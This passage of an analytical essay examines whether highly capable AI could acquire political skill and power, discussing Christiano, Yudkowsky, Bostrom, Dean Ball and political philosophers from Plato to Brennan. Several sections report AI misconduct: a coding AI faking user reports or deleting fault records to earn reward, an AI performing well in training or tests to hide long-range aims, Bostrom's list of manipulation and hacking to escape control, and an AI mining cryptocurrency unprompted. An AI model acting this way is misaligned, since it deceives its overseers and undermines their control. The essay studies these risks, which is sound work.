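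Strategy also often means reacting quickly, which takes less foresight. The forecaster whose error doubles each period has a useless forecast after 20 periods if she measures only once. If she measures again every period and corrects her course, her error never grows beyond twice its original size. A machine that reads every report as it arrives and responds within seconds could use its speed to make up for much of what it cannot predict.

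A good strategist also avoids situations that demand foresight. One reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* remarked that only a fool gets into a position where he needs genius to achieve what he could have had by staying out of it. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested asking a superintelligent machine for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Cities already plan this way for earthquakes by requiring houses that will survive one, since nobody can predict when the next will strike.

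These replies show that good strategy is possible without good foresight, but they apply less to rulers than to traders. A trader can sell within a second of changing his mind, while a government cannot undo a declaration of war when the first reports look bad. Even a correction that a machine worked out in seconds might need months of debate in parliament.

### Long-range aims from short tasks

Barak and Edelman also expected AI to stick to short-term goals because of how it is trained. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when the result is good. If the reward comes only after many steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the attempt, success may be too rare for the system to learn from it. With a 10% chance of ruin at each step, a system would complete 10 steps about 35% of the time, but 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. Developers therefore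 have reason to reward short pieces of work, and Barak and Edelman expected systems trained this way to have goals that, by default, covered only the current piece. In 2022 reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. AI companies have since made it a standard part of training language models, so it matters more now whether Barak and Edelman were right.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, agreed with much of the essay. He too thought that AI would have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and he was sceptical of stories in which a machine outwits humanity with extremely deep plans. But he thought that AI systems might acquire long-range aims even if their developers only wanted them to do short tasks.

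A company that wants an AI to write software could have people read the code and judge the reasoning behind it, or it could run the code and reward the AI if users seem happy in the first hour. Christiano thought that companies would often choose to judge results, because this tends to produce better software. But it also rewards an AI that fakes the users' reports or deletes the records of a fault. If the company discovers the cheating months later, marks those cases as bad and trains the AI on them, the AI may learn not to cheat. Or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that people would discover months later, which requires it to take into account what will happen that far ahead. Every later correction could make it plan further ahead. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that cheating would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

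He also described a more speculative possibility. An AI that had somehow picked up a long-range aim would have reason to do well at its short tasks during training, because training might otherwise change the aim. Its developers would see good work whether or not it had such an aim. Christiano thought there was about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that simple remedies would not fix.

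Edelman replied that a cheating AI would harm the company that used it, much as a dishonest employee does, so companies would have a strong motive to catch it. He also doubted that an AI could hide its cheating almost perfectly. Barak thought managers who did not understand the code could still keep control by insisting that each piece of work improve something they could measure, such as how fast a website loads. Christiano compared this to people with no knowledge of software supervising Amazon's senior engineers, if those engineers cared only about looking good that day. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment that could settle the matter, and they disagreed partly about how careful companies would be.

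If Christiano is right, the limits on foresight protect people less than Barak and Edelman hoped. An AI might predict the next decade no better than a cabinet minister and still have aims that extend that far. Barak and Edelman expected people to defend themselves with AIs that do short tasks, but those AIs might not side with people if they had picked up long-range aims in the same way.

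## The view that political skill is a mental ability machines can acquire

A machine with aims decades into the future would still need people to work with it, or at least not to switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, thinks intelligence includes the ability to win people over. In his view, people define intelligence too narrowly if they expect machines that excel at mathematics to be poor at persuasion because great mathematicians are rarely known for it.

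He and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that nerds don't run the world and that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, chief executives or pop stars. But by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. It includes the ability to reach the moon, to move a crowd to tears and to aim a rifle. They point out that the brain produces charisma, often unconsciously, just as it produces skill at engineering.

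The view is right that a skill can be mental without being what IQ tests measure, and the political skill that Ferris and colleagues studied may be an example. If intelligence covers everything human brains do better than mouse brains, a more intelligent machine will be better at politics by definition, but we still have to ask whether anyone can build one. The argument therefore depends on the factual assumption that computers can eventually do whatever brains do.

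Some of a leader's charm also depends on things outside his brain: his height, his voice and, above all, his audience. A crowd may weep when a veteran talks about his dead friends but feel nothing when a machine says the same words, because the machine had no friends to lose. The machine could write the speech for the veteran, as human speechwriters do, but it would still need him to deliver it.

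Cole Wyeth, in *intelligence as privilege escalation*, agrees that charm is largely a kind of intelligence, and he notes that popular YouTubers are also competing mentally. But he thinks voters have a reason to avoid a brilliant schemer, because they can more easily check that a candidate with simple, firm principles will serve their interests. This might disadvantage a machine more than a person, because people have more reason to distrust what it tells them the more persuasive they believe it is.

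Yudkowsky also doubts that powerful people are as ordinary as their critics suppose. He once attended a gathering where about half the guests were chief executives, and they struck him as smarter than people like to think. He admits that these may not have been typical executives, since the organisers were unusual in inviting him.

### The chess player in the top tier

People sometimes say that there are many kinds of ability, so no person or machine could simply be better than the best people. Yudkowsky mocks a version of this idea in his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman considers himself a top-tier chess player, but most of his neighbours would name Mr. Neumann as the town's champion. Mr. Humman disagrees because he is very good at one particular opening, while he thinks Neumann, as an all-rounder, must be a master of nothing.

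Another character, Tessa, answers him in a passage quoted in apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025). She grants that chess strength is more complicated than a single number, because it consists of many small differences in skill that don't all favour the same player. But she says most of those differences favour Neumann in the positions that usually come up when the two men play.

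Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players, show how much the size of a gap in skill matters. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points. That is 64% with a lead of 100 points, 91% with a lead of 400 and 99% with a lead of 800. A favourite opening may often save a player from losing to a slightly stronger opponent, but hardly ever to a far stronger one.

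The story is a good answer to the claim that variety among skills prevents one mind from being much better overall. It is a weaker guide to politics, which has no rating system and no fixed rules. Unlike Mr. Humman in his games against Neumann, a government can call in its neighbours when it is losing, or pass a law that forbids its opponent to take part.

### From one ability to the others

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided intelligence into abilities that matter for gaining power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists six, with what an AI might use each one for:

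- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support, influence people's actions and escape their control
- hacking, to steal money and computers, and also to escape control
- technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, to earn money that it could spend on the rest

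Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers" only when an AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, a far higher standard than being better than the best human. An AI could be more persuasive than any person and still not meet that standard, because every party, advertiser and government would also be persuading people, many with AIs of their own.

An AI would not have to start with all six abilities. Bostrom suggests that it could use a few narrow skills to develop others, so one that was very good at AI research might build social skills for itself. Someone in the *superintelligence 8* discussion added that an AI brilliant at social manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it. An AI with ordinary social skills might persuade them with a lot of money, which it could get by hacking or running a business.

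If this is right, superhuman skill at mathematics might still lead to political skill, through AI research. But some abilities are much easier to gain in private than others. An AI can practise hacking on its own computers, where a break-in succeeds or fails within seconds. It can test ideas for AI research by training small models and measuring the results. Technology research is slower, because someone has to build the device or grow the cells. Earning money requires customers, though a trading system can learn a lot from old prices.

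An AI can also learn much of what people know about handling other people by studying. It can read histories, memoirs, court transcripts and textbooks on negotiation, and learn that people are often more willing to accept an offer that lets them save face. But a minister who wants to pass a budget also needs to know which two colleagues hate each other and which one will support the budget in return for a new bridge. Nobody publishes this information, and it may be out of date by next month. A system that had improved its own ability to learn would pick it up faster, but only once people let it into their private discussions.

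Buying an ability also has limits. A rich machine could hire lobbyists, but it would need some political skill to tell the good ones from the frauds and to stop them working for someone else. Other people might also refuse to let it get rich. One participant in the reading group worried that an AI could acquire much of the world's wealth by trading shares, and another replied that governments would shut the stock markets first. That may be too confident, because shutting them would ruin many voters' pensions, and a careful trader could spread its holdings so that nobody noticed how much it had. Still, an AI cannot count on turning one ability into another while people are free to change the rules.

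### One lifetime and many skills

A second argument for Yudkowsky's view doesn't depend on machines teaching themselves anything. People have to specialise because life is short. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for forty years has 80,000 hours for all his skills. If he gives 60,000 to mathematics, he has 20,000 left for politics, while a rival who went into politics at 22 gets four times as much practice. Mathematicians might be mediocre politicians for this reason alone, even if the same brain could have learned either job.

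Developers can train one system in mathematics, programming, negotiation and accounting without spending a decade on each, as a person might have to. They still face a trade-off between fields, because computing costs money and training on one task can damage performance on another. But the limit is their budget rather than a human lifespan, and a large company can spend more on training than any person could spend on an education.

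A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* observed that people have different capacities and must combine them to pursue complicated goals. Power therefore goes to those best placed to direct the group. If a single system had the capacities of an engineer, a lawyer and a party manager, it would depend less on a group whose members might refuse to follow it. It would still need the cooperation of everyone outside the group.

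Developers also have a commercial reason to train these skills. Training tends to correct only the faults that affect the work. Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion, believed wild conspiracy theories, but they never made him lose a game. An AI trained only to prove theorems could be just as foolish about people. But customers will pay a great deal for a system that can run a sales team or a whole company, and such a system must plan, negotiate, manage budgets and get people to do what it asks. These skills are much closer to governing than chess is, so developers could build an AI with political skill without setting out to.

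Customers may still prefer specialised systems, as they prefer specialised lawyers. An AI that protects a bank from hackers, for example, doesn't need to know how to give a speech. A system that was better than every human at all of these tasks could then still be worse at each one than a machine specialised in it. Specialisation therefore doesn't protect people from a machine that surpasses them at everything, but it may make it harder for one machine to dominate all the others.

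### Learning politics without replays

A chess program can play millions of games against itself, get a clear result from each, and return to the position where it went wrong to try another move. A prime minister who loses a confidence vote cannot rerun it with different tactics. Politicians get few attempts at the things that matter most, the results may take years to arrive, and the people they dealt with last time remember what happened. If learning politics requires practice in real politics, a machine would have to learn it at roughly human speed.

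Part of the reply is that much political work is conversation, and machines can have far more conversations than people can. A person who has twenty conversations a day for fifty years has about 365,000, fewer than a popular chatbot has in a day. If its developers trained the chatbot on how those conversations went, it could use more examples than any politician has seen to learn what calms an angry customer or changes a doubter's mind. Researchers can already measure this kind of persuasion in short experiments.

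These are mostly conversations between strangers with little at stake. They offer little practice at keeping a coalition together, where each partner watches how the leader treats the others and a promise to one may insult another. Developers could have AIs play the partners and run the same coalition crisis thousands of times with different choices. But the system might learn only to manage simulated politicians, who could be more reasonable or easier to flatter than real ones. Developers could find out only by comparing its results with what happens among real people, which would still be slow, though they would need less of it.

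A machine might also start with smaller posts. It could run a shop, then a chain of shops, then a city's transport department. Its developers could give every copy the lessons from thousands of such posts, far more than any human apprentice could hold. The need to practise on real people would then delay machines in acquiring political skill but not prevent them from doing so. The length of the delay would depend partly on how quickly people gave them such posts.

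### Mice, elephants and language

The comparison between humans and mice is meant to show that a large gain in intelligence brings an enormous gain in power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted this. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their power over nature, but Davis pointed out that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer may be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants are far more intelligent than mice but don't rule them.

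*Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* suggests that humans may have become much more powerful than other animals because they became just intelligent enough for complex language, which lets billions of people combine what they know across centuries. A person is more powerful than a chimpanzee because he has guns and metal cages, which many people developed by trial and error, not a single genius working from nothing. A machine would not gain the same advantage over us, because we already have language.

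The history of our species fits this explanation fairly well. Someone in the reading group noted that human capabilities have grown enormously in the past 20,000 years, and that changes in human intelligence cannot account for it. Another participant replied that Old Stone Age people had already spread over most of the planet, which chimpanzees never did. They had no writing, farms or cities, so being cleverer than other apes seems to have helped even before knowledge accumulated on a large scale. But they had language, so we can't tell from their success how far intelligence would have taken them without it.

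If shared knowledge is the source of human power, machines may still gain a great deal of power, because they are better at sharing what they know. A child needs years to absorb a small part of what people pass on through speech and writing, while a trained AI can be copied in full within hours. Wikipedia's text fits in about 20 gigabytes, as one reply to the language argument noted. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a single brilliant machine would be as far above us as we are above mice, but it is less reassuring about a large population of machines that learn from one another.

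### The dispute over Dean Ball's essay

Dean Ball writes about AI policy and advised the Trump White House on it. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he argues that machines would be very unlikely to take over the world even if they became far more intelligent than people and good at politics too. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and he strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within ten years.

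Ball mainly argues that intelligence is different from knowledge. He imagines a baby with an IQ of 1,000 raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would ever invent all of modern science, because most of it depends on experiments that nobody had done. Much knowledge is also scattered or secret. At the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, he says, no single employee knows how to do everything the company does. To take over, a machine would need capital and knowledge that others deliberately hide. It would also have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence could not predict well, and get past many procedures that include human oversight. Ball doesn't think any one of these obstacles would be enough to stop a machine, and bases his confidence on their combination.

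*It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply from the same year, goes through the four obstacles in turn:

| Obstacle | The reply | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | An experimental AI called ROME began mining cryptocurrency during its training, though nobody had told it to | AIs can get some money, but this is a long way from the budget of a state |
| Complex systems | People reshape the world without predicting it perfectly, and a machine need only do better than they do | Right, though it leaves open how much better a machine would do |
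| Hidden knowledge | In 2025, nine TSMC engineers were caught after photographing over 1,000 images of secret chip processes | Secrets leak, but a thief must still build the factory |
| Human oversight | An AI could deceive the people who are supposed to check it | Plausible for one official, harder for many who compare notes |

The best historical example for this reply is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, where at least eight spies worked for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government still did not test its own bomb until 1949, even though it had a state's factories, mines and scientists. The stolen knowledge saved time, but the Soviet government still needed all of these resources.

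The reply also rejects the comparison to a baby, since an AI would start with much of what humanity has written. That seems right, and it matters especially for political skill, because people have written a great deal about how to gain power. Those writings would help less with working out what a particular official is currently thinking.

Ball's point about experiments also applies to politics. Suppose a negotiation takes 100 days, 20 for thinking and 80 for waiting while the other side consults its members and votes. A machine that thought instantly would finish in 80 days, only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a share *w* of the time goes to things other than thinking, faster thinking can speed up the whole by a factor of at most 1/*w*. Cleverer thinking might save more time by finding a deal that needs fewer votes.

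The case for the combination depends on whether the obstacles are independent. If they are, a machine with a 70% chance of overcoming each of the four would overcome all of them only about 24% of the time. But a machine that was superb at persuasion could use it to raise money, get secrets out of employees and reassure inspectors. Its chances at each obstacle would then rise or fall together, and its chance of overcoming all four could be much closer to 70%. Political skill is therefore more important to Ball's argument than his list suggests, because it is the ability most likely to help with several obstacles at once.

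*what if superintelligence is just weak*, another reply, argues that Ball refutes the idea of an all-powerful machine when a machine would only have to be better than us. One reader added that Ball's argument, if it worked, would also prove that humans could not cause human extinction. That goes too far, because the people who could start a nuclear war already have the capital, secrets and authority to do so from their governments, while a newcomer would have to get them first.

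Another reader thought the real disagreement was about which tasks are too hard for even a very intelligent machine. He suspected that using a disease to kill everyone might be too hard, but he was sure that such a machine could persuade and scheme.

The same reply to Ball also discusses a later world in which AI runs factories, laboratories and the media and makes military decisions. It quotes Ball's own expectation that AI will become so embedded in critical infrastructure and large organisations that life without it will be hard to imagine. The obstacles he lists would then be much lower, and the machines might not need to be especially good at politics, because people would already have given them the money, the information and many of the inspectors' jobs.

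## The view that ruling is not a job for specialists

People who gave machines the money, the information and the inspectors' jobs would be acting on a very old idea, that whoever knows best how to do a job should be in charge of it. Plato, its most famous defender, argued for it in the *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. He thought philosophers should lead the state because they can grasp what is eternal and unchanging, while other people lose their way among things that keep changing.

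### Plato's navigator

Plato compares a city to a ship whose owner represents the people and whose sailors represent the politicians. The owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They admire whoever is best at persuading or forcing the owner to give up the helm. Only one man has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds, and Plato expects the crew to call him a stargazer and a good-for-nothing.

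Plato used the analogy of a ship to explain why experts rarely rule. Gaining control of the ship takes a different skill from steering it, and a crew that doesn't believe in navigation cannot tell who is good at it.

The rulers in Plato's ideal city would spend ten years on mathematics, starting at the age of twenty. They would study arithmetic, geometry, astronomy and the theory of musical harmony, to turn their minds from things they can see to things they can understand only by reasoning. They would then spend five years on philosophical argument and fifteen in military command and junior office. The best of them would start taking turns at ruling only at fifty. Even Plato did not think that mathematics was enough, since he wanted his rulers to spend longer in practical posts than on mathematics.

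The comparison with a ship assumes that governing is a craft with an agreed goal. Passengers choose a ship that is going where they want to go, and the navigator only has to get them there. If half of them wanted to go to Crete and half to Sicily, he could use his knowledge of the winds to estimate how long each voyage would take, but not to decide which one to make. Citizens often disagree in this way about what their government should aim for, and they cannot easily move to another country.

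Plato would answer that philosophers know what is good, so they know what a city should aim for as well as how to achieve it. His case therefore depends on such knowledge existing and on other people being able to tell who has it. Plato also compares philosophers to painters who wipe a tablet clean before they start, and says they would refuse to make laws for a city until it was clean too. But the people in a city, unlike a tablet, have plans of their own.

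### Particular cases

Aristotle studied under Plato for about twenty years and disagreed with him about what rulers need to know. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but that nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do. He thinks this is because practical wisdom deals with particular cases as well as general truths, and people learn about particular cases from experience, which takes time.

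In Aristotle's example, someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will probably make people healthier, while someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will not. He therefore advises people to take the opinions of the experienced as seriously as proofs, even when they cannot prove them.

This argument is against inexperience, so it would not disqualify a mathematician who had also spent twenty years in government, and it mostly does not apply to Plato's fifty-year-old rulers. One exception to it is Alexander the Great, whom Aristotle taught. He became king at twenty and conquered the Persian Empire, though his own empire broke up soon after his death.

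Aristotle also argued that the wisest citizen may decide less well alone than with others who are individually less wise. The philosopher David Estlund illustrates this with a school test in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), a paper on rule by those who know most. The best student would score higher working with the next few best than alone. If she knows 90% of the answers and a friend knows half of those she misses, together they could reach 95%, provided they could tell which of them was right. But Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would gain nothing. He thought that such a person ought to rule.

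Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, asked in a 1957 BBC radio talk what politicians with good judgement know that others don't. In the published text, Berlin (1996) answers that they understand a particular situation, including its people, dangers and hopes. They combine many changing, overlapping details into a single pattern, and sense what will work. Berlin thought that Bismarck and Franklin Roosevelt had this ability, and that Newton, Einstein and Bertrand Russell conspicuously lacked it. Horcher (2026) notes that the scholar Ryan Patrick Hanley has compared Berlin's account with Aristotle's.

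Berlin also explains why a science of politics would not replace this gift. A statesman in a crisis could ask specialists to collect similar cases from history and find what they have in common. But there would be few such cases, and a rule based only on what they share would be too general to help. It might also leave out the detail that made the difference. Berlin thinks scientific training can even make people worse at politics, because they expect laboratory methods to work on a society and may try to change people who don't behave as their theory predicts.

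Berlin's examples are less persuasive than his description, because he chose men who had already succeeded. If a thousand politicians each guessed the results of ten coin tosses, we would expect about one of them to get all ten right, and he would seem exceptionally skilled. Berlin remarks that men of good judgement seem to have more than their share of luck. The best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments tended to start by asking how often similar events had happened before, whereas Berlin says that successful statesmen do not mainly ask how a situation resembles earlier ones. Statistics seem to help political judgement more than he allowed, though he could still be right about a minister who has an hour to respond to a coup, since the tournaments tested predictions, not actions.

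### Knowledge that nobody has in full

Even a ruler with Bismarck's gift would know very little of what the members of a society know between them. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued on these grounds against central planning, in which one authority directs the whole economy. He grants that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is idle, another that a cargo ship is about to leave half empty. Officials cannot learn such things from statistics, which lump together items that differ in place or quality. To use this knowledge, they must leave the decision to the person on the spot or get that person's active cooperation.

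Hayek thought that prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. His example was a shortage of tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price of a unit of tin rises from $100 to $120. A manufacturer that can use another metal for $110 will switch to it, while one that values the tin at $200 will keep buying. Neither needs to know about the mine. To get the same result, a planner would need to know both firms' figures, and both firms would have a reason to exaggerate how badly they needed tin.

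The argument supports leaving many decisions to other people, but it doesn't show that a specialist should not be prime minister, because no prime minister decides who gets the tin. Somebody still has to decide how much to spend on an army and whether to allow the death penalty, since markets don't settle those questions.

Hayek also describes the economic problem as how to use resources for ends whose relative importance only individuals know. A transport expert can work out that a new road would save each commuter ten minutes a day, but each commuter knows better than the expert what those ten minutes are worth to him.

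### Why knowing better does not make someone the boss

Estlund thinks that even a ruler who overcame all these difficulties and reliably knew what the government ought to do would need something more to justify her power. He accepts that some political questions have right answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". It is the same mistake as thinking that a surgeon's skill entitles her to operate on an unwilling patient.

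Estlund requires political authority to have a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. A point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken. But not every objection counts. Someone cannot block a government because it does not make them king or because it gives too much power to the fairies. Estlund doesn't say exactly which points of view are qualified, but he thinks sensible people can disagree about who is politically wise. For example, he thinks someone can reasonably deny the pope's moral authority even if the pope really does know best. If so, no one can justify ruling others by claiming to be wiser than they are.

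The hardest case for Estlund is a proposal by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill to give every adult at least one vote and better-educated people more. This would keep the benefit of hearing many opinions while giving extra weight to the opinions more likely to be right. It is also much easier to check whether someone has a degree than whether they are wise. And Estlund accepts that no reasonable person would deny that a well-educated population tends to govern itself better.

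He replies that the educated part of a population may differ from the rest in other ways, some of them harmful. Suppose a group decides ten questions in every hundred better because of its education, but fifteen worse because of a prejudice common among its members. Giving the group more votes would then make government worse. The members might all mean well and never notice the prejudice.

A reformer could choose a sample of educated people that matched the population in race, class, gender and religion, but nobody could reliably check whether it contained too many racists. Educated people might also be more likely to have some harmful trait that nobody has thought to look for. Estlund argues that this worry isn't unreasonable, given the history of governments that privileged some citizens over others. An objector doesn't have to prove that the bias exists, because a reasonable worry is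 enough to defeat the justification.

This standard is very demanding. Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would also rule out democracy and every other plausible political arrangement. It seems just as reasonable to suspect a majority of hidden prejudice as to suspect graduates. Estlund replies that he has not tried to show that everyone should have an equal vote, and he doubts that they always should. He therefore has a good argument against people who claim power because they are wise, but he still needs a different argument for whatever system should replace them.

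### The right to competent government

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, starts from the people who suffer when a government decides badly. He asks the reader to imagine three juries that convict a defendant, one after ignoring the evidence, one because of a conspiracy theory, and one because the defendant is a Muslim. Enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant were guilty. The court also could not excuse itself by pointing out that most juries do their job properly, because this defendant's freedom depended on this jury.

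Brennan thinks the same is true of governments. Their decisions can take away people's property, freedom or lives, and those people cannot refuse to take part. He concludes that citizens have a right to have competent and reasonable people make such decisions competently and reasonably. He calls this the competence principle and applies it to voters as well as officials, because voters choose who will hold power over everyone, including children and those who voted the other way. Brennan denies that anyone has a basic right to vote, because a vote is a small share of power over other people.

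Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he claims that ignorant or unreasonable people should not be in charge of others, which is much easier to accept than the claim that experts should be in charge because they know more. Similarly, a passenger can object to a drunk pilot without claiming the right to fly the plane.

Brennan considers an exam for voters, covering the candidates and some basic social science. He admits it would misclassify some voters. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates may fail the exam but still vote well by following the advice of her clever, well-informed sister. People could also reasonably disagree about whether the exam should require economics in an election mainly about civil liberties. Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement and grants that an exam seems to violate it. But he argues that letting incompetent people hold power over others is a greater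 injustice, and that an exam would probably lead to better government, though he says nobody knows for sure.

If incompetent voting is as dangerous as Brennan believes, the fact that everyone had a say is a poor answer to someone whose country it has ruined. The comparison with juries is weaker as a guide to a remedy. A judge can question twelve jurors and dismiss one without changing who governs the country. An exam for tens of millions of voters would be expensive, and it could be abused. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting. A new exam need not have that purpose, but whichever party controlled the questions could use it to exclude its opponents.

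There may also be a way to get competent rulers without excluding anyone from voting. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy can put a particularly competent group of people in office while avoiding Estlund's worry about hidden bias. This makes sense of how most democracies treat specialists, who draft policies and run central banks while politicians answer to voters for the results. But the argument depends on the democracy being well designed, since elections can reward charm or money instead of competence.

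### Government by machine

Steven James Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, goes much further than Brennan, because he doubts that any human is competent to govern. He points out that a government has to deal with nearly 200 countries, each with its own economy, politics and religion, which is far more than a person can keep in mind at once. He adds that people favour their own groups, enjoy political conflict and learn little from one another's mistakes. In contrast, when one self-driving car meets someone driving the wrong way, the lesson can go to every other car at once. Bartlett expects a government run by AI to make mistakes too, so he wants people to introduce it gradually. He also thinks people might learn to govern themselves better if they faced their limitations.

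Bartlett exaggerates some of these limits, since governments have used files and civil servants for centuries to handle more information than one person can remember. The larger problem with his argument is that he sets aside the debate about what "good government" means and assumes that any enlightened answer would include being intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective. A passenger still tells a self-driving car where to go, so the car, like Plato's ship, is a good comparison for government only if everyone has agreed on the destination.

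Better decisions would not settle whose goals the machine served. Suppose a dam would provide electricity for two million homes but flood a valley where 3,000 people live. Two machines could make the same estimates of the cost, the rainfall and how much the families in the valley would suffer. They would still give opposite advice if one's goal was to raise average income and the other's was to protect people from losing their homes. Neither would have made a mistake that more intelligence could correct.

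The machine could survey people about what they want, but it would then need a rule for combining their answers. If a policy gives sixty people $100 each and costs forty people $200 each, it would win a vote because most people gain. It would fail if the machine added up everyone's money, because the gains come to $6,000 and the losses to $8,000. A machine could calculate both results instantly, but choosing between the two rules would be a political decision, whether a parliament, a company or the machine itself made it.

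A more capable machine could meet some of the older objections. It could gain experience in many posts at once, which would answer Aristotle's complaint about the young. Berlin argued against people who hoped to govern by general laws, but modern AI systems learn from huge numbers of examples. They can recognise a face even though nobody can write down the rule they use, and they might learn to recognise a political crisis in a similar way if they saw enough crises from the inside. Hayek's argument would be harder to meet. A machine could read millions of reports that no planning board had time for, and it could leave local decisions to local copies of itself. But it would still depend on people to tell it what they know and want, and firms could exaggerate their need for tin to a machine as easily as to an official.

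If the machine became so wise that consulting people added nothing, Aristotle's exception would put it in charge. Estlund's requirement would not, because reasonable people could still doubt the machine's wisdom or suspect it of hidden bias. Testing could remove part of that suspicion, because researchers can give a machine thousands of invented cases that differ only in a person's race, which they cannot do with a voter. But they could not test for a bias that nobody had thought of, and a machine with its own aims might behave well during the tests to win people's trust.

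Brennan's paper is about voters, but his principle might also give ministers a good reason to consult the machine, and to explain themselves when they rejected its advice. If it made far fewer errors than any cabinet, citizens could complain that ministers who ignored it were exposing them to needless risk, like a doctor who refuses to use a reliable test. This would not justify giving the machine the final decision about the dam, because the disagreement there was about goals. People could still vote to let it decide such things, perhaps because it was so capable. Its authority would then come from the vote, and they would be much safer if they could still vote to take that authority back.

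## Does skill in one field carry over to managing people?

Plato wanted future rulers to spend ten years on mathematics because he expected it to prepare their minds for government. He assumed far transfer, in which skill at one task helps with a very different one. Psychologists have tested transfer since 1901, and economists have more recently measured whether people who excel at a job also manage others well.

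### Why transfer is hard

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word on printed pages that contained both *e* and *s* until they were considerably faster. Before and after this training, the participants also took tests on similar tasks, such as marking words that contained other letters. If the practice had strengthened a general power of observation, it should have helped with any letters. In another paper in the series, which has the same title, Woodworth and Thorndike (1901) concluded that improving one mental function need not improve similar ones, and might even harm them. Practice on one task improved another only where the two had "identical elements". The study included only six people, but the conclusion has held up well.

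Someone who has practised finding the letters *e* and *s* has learned to move her eyes quickly along a line, which helps her find any pair of letters, but her practice at noticing those two in particular doesn't help with others. A mathematician who becomes a minister could likewise use her ability to follow the figures in a budget, spot a contradiction in a report and keep working on a hard problem for weeks. But she would not have learned from mathematics to recognise when a colleague who says "I'll think about it" means no.

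The theory's weakness is that "element" is vague. Someone could claim that logical reasoning is an element of every task, so skill in mathematics should help with everything. We therefore need to see how experts perform on tasks that resemble their own but lack the patterns they know.

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how well chess players of different skill remember positions. A master, a good club player and a beginner looked at positions from real games for five seconds each, then tried to rebuild them from memory. In positions with about two dozen pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Later researchers tested many more players and found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions.

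Chase and Simon explained that a chess master remembers familiar groups of pieces, such as a king sheltering behind three pawns, where a beginner remembers each piece separately. The master has learned thousands of these groups, but few of them appear when the pieces are placed at random. So the master's memory for chess does not come from an extraordinary general memory. If expertise in other fields works the same way, much of what makes a mathematician brilliant is knowledge of mathematical patterns, few of which appear in a cabinet meeting.

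Many teachers have hoped that chess or music lessons would make children cleverer in general. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that children who took chess lessons did better in mathematics and other subjects by about a third of a standard deviation. But few of the studies had compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity, so the children might have improved because they were excited or got more attention. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet reported that the benefits of chess, music and memory training tended to shrink or disappear in better-designed studies. In 2019, they and colleagues combined many earlier meta-analyses and found that the average effect on tasks unlike the training was about zero, after allowing for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

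Most of these courses lasted weeks or months, and the researchers measured performance in school subjects and on mental tests. Nobody has run a randomized experiment on whether twenty years of mathematics makes people better at running a ministry. But if there were a large general benefit, some of it should have appeared in the better studies, so the advantage Plato hoped for is probably small.

### Clear and misleading feedback

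A mathematician could still learn politics by practising, as she learned mathematics. How quickly she improved would depend on the feedback she got after each mistake. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is late, missing or misleading.

One of Hogarth's examples is a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues with his fingers, predicted that some would develop typhoid, and was repeatedly right. But he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, which killed some of them, and each correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

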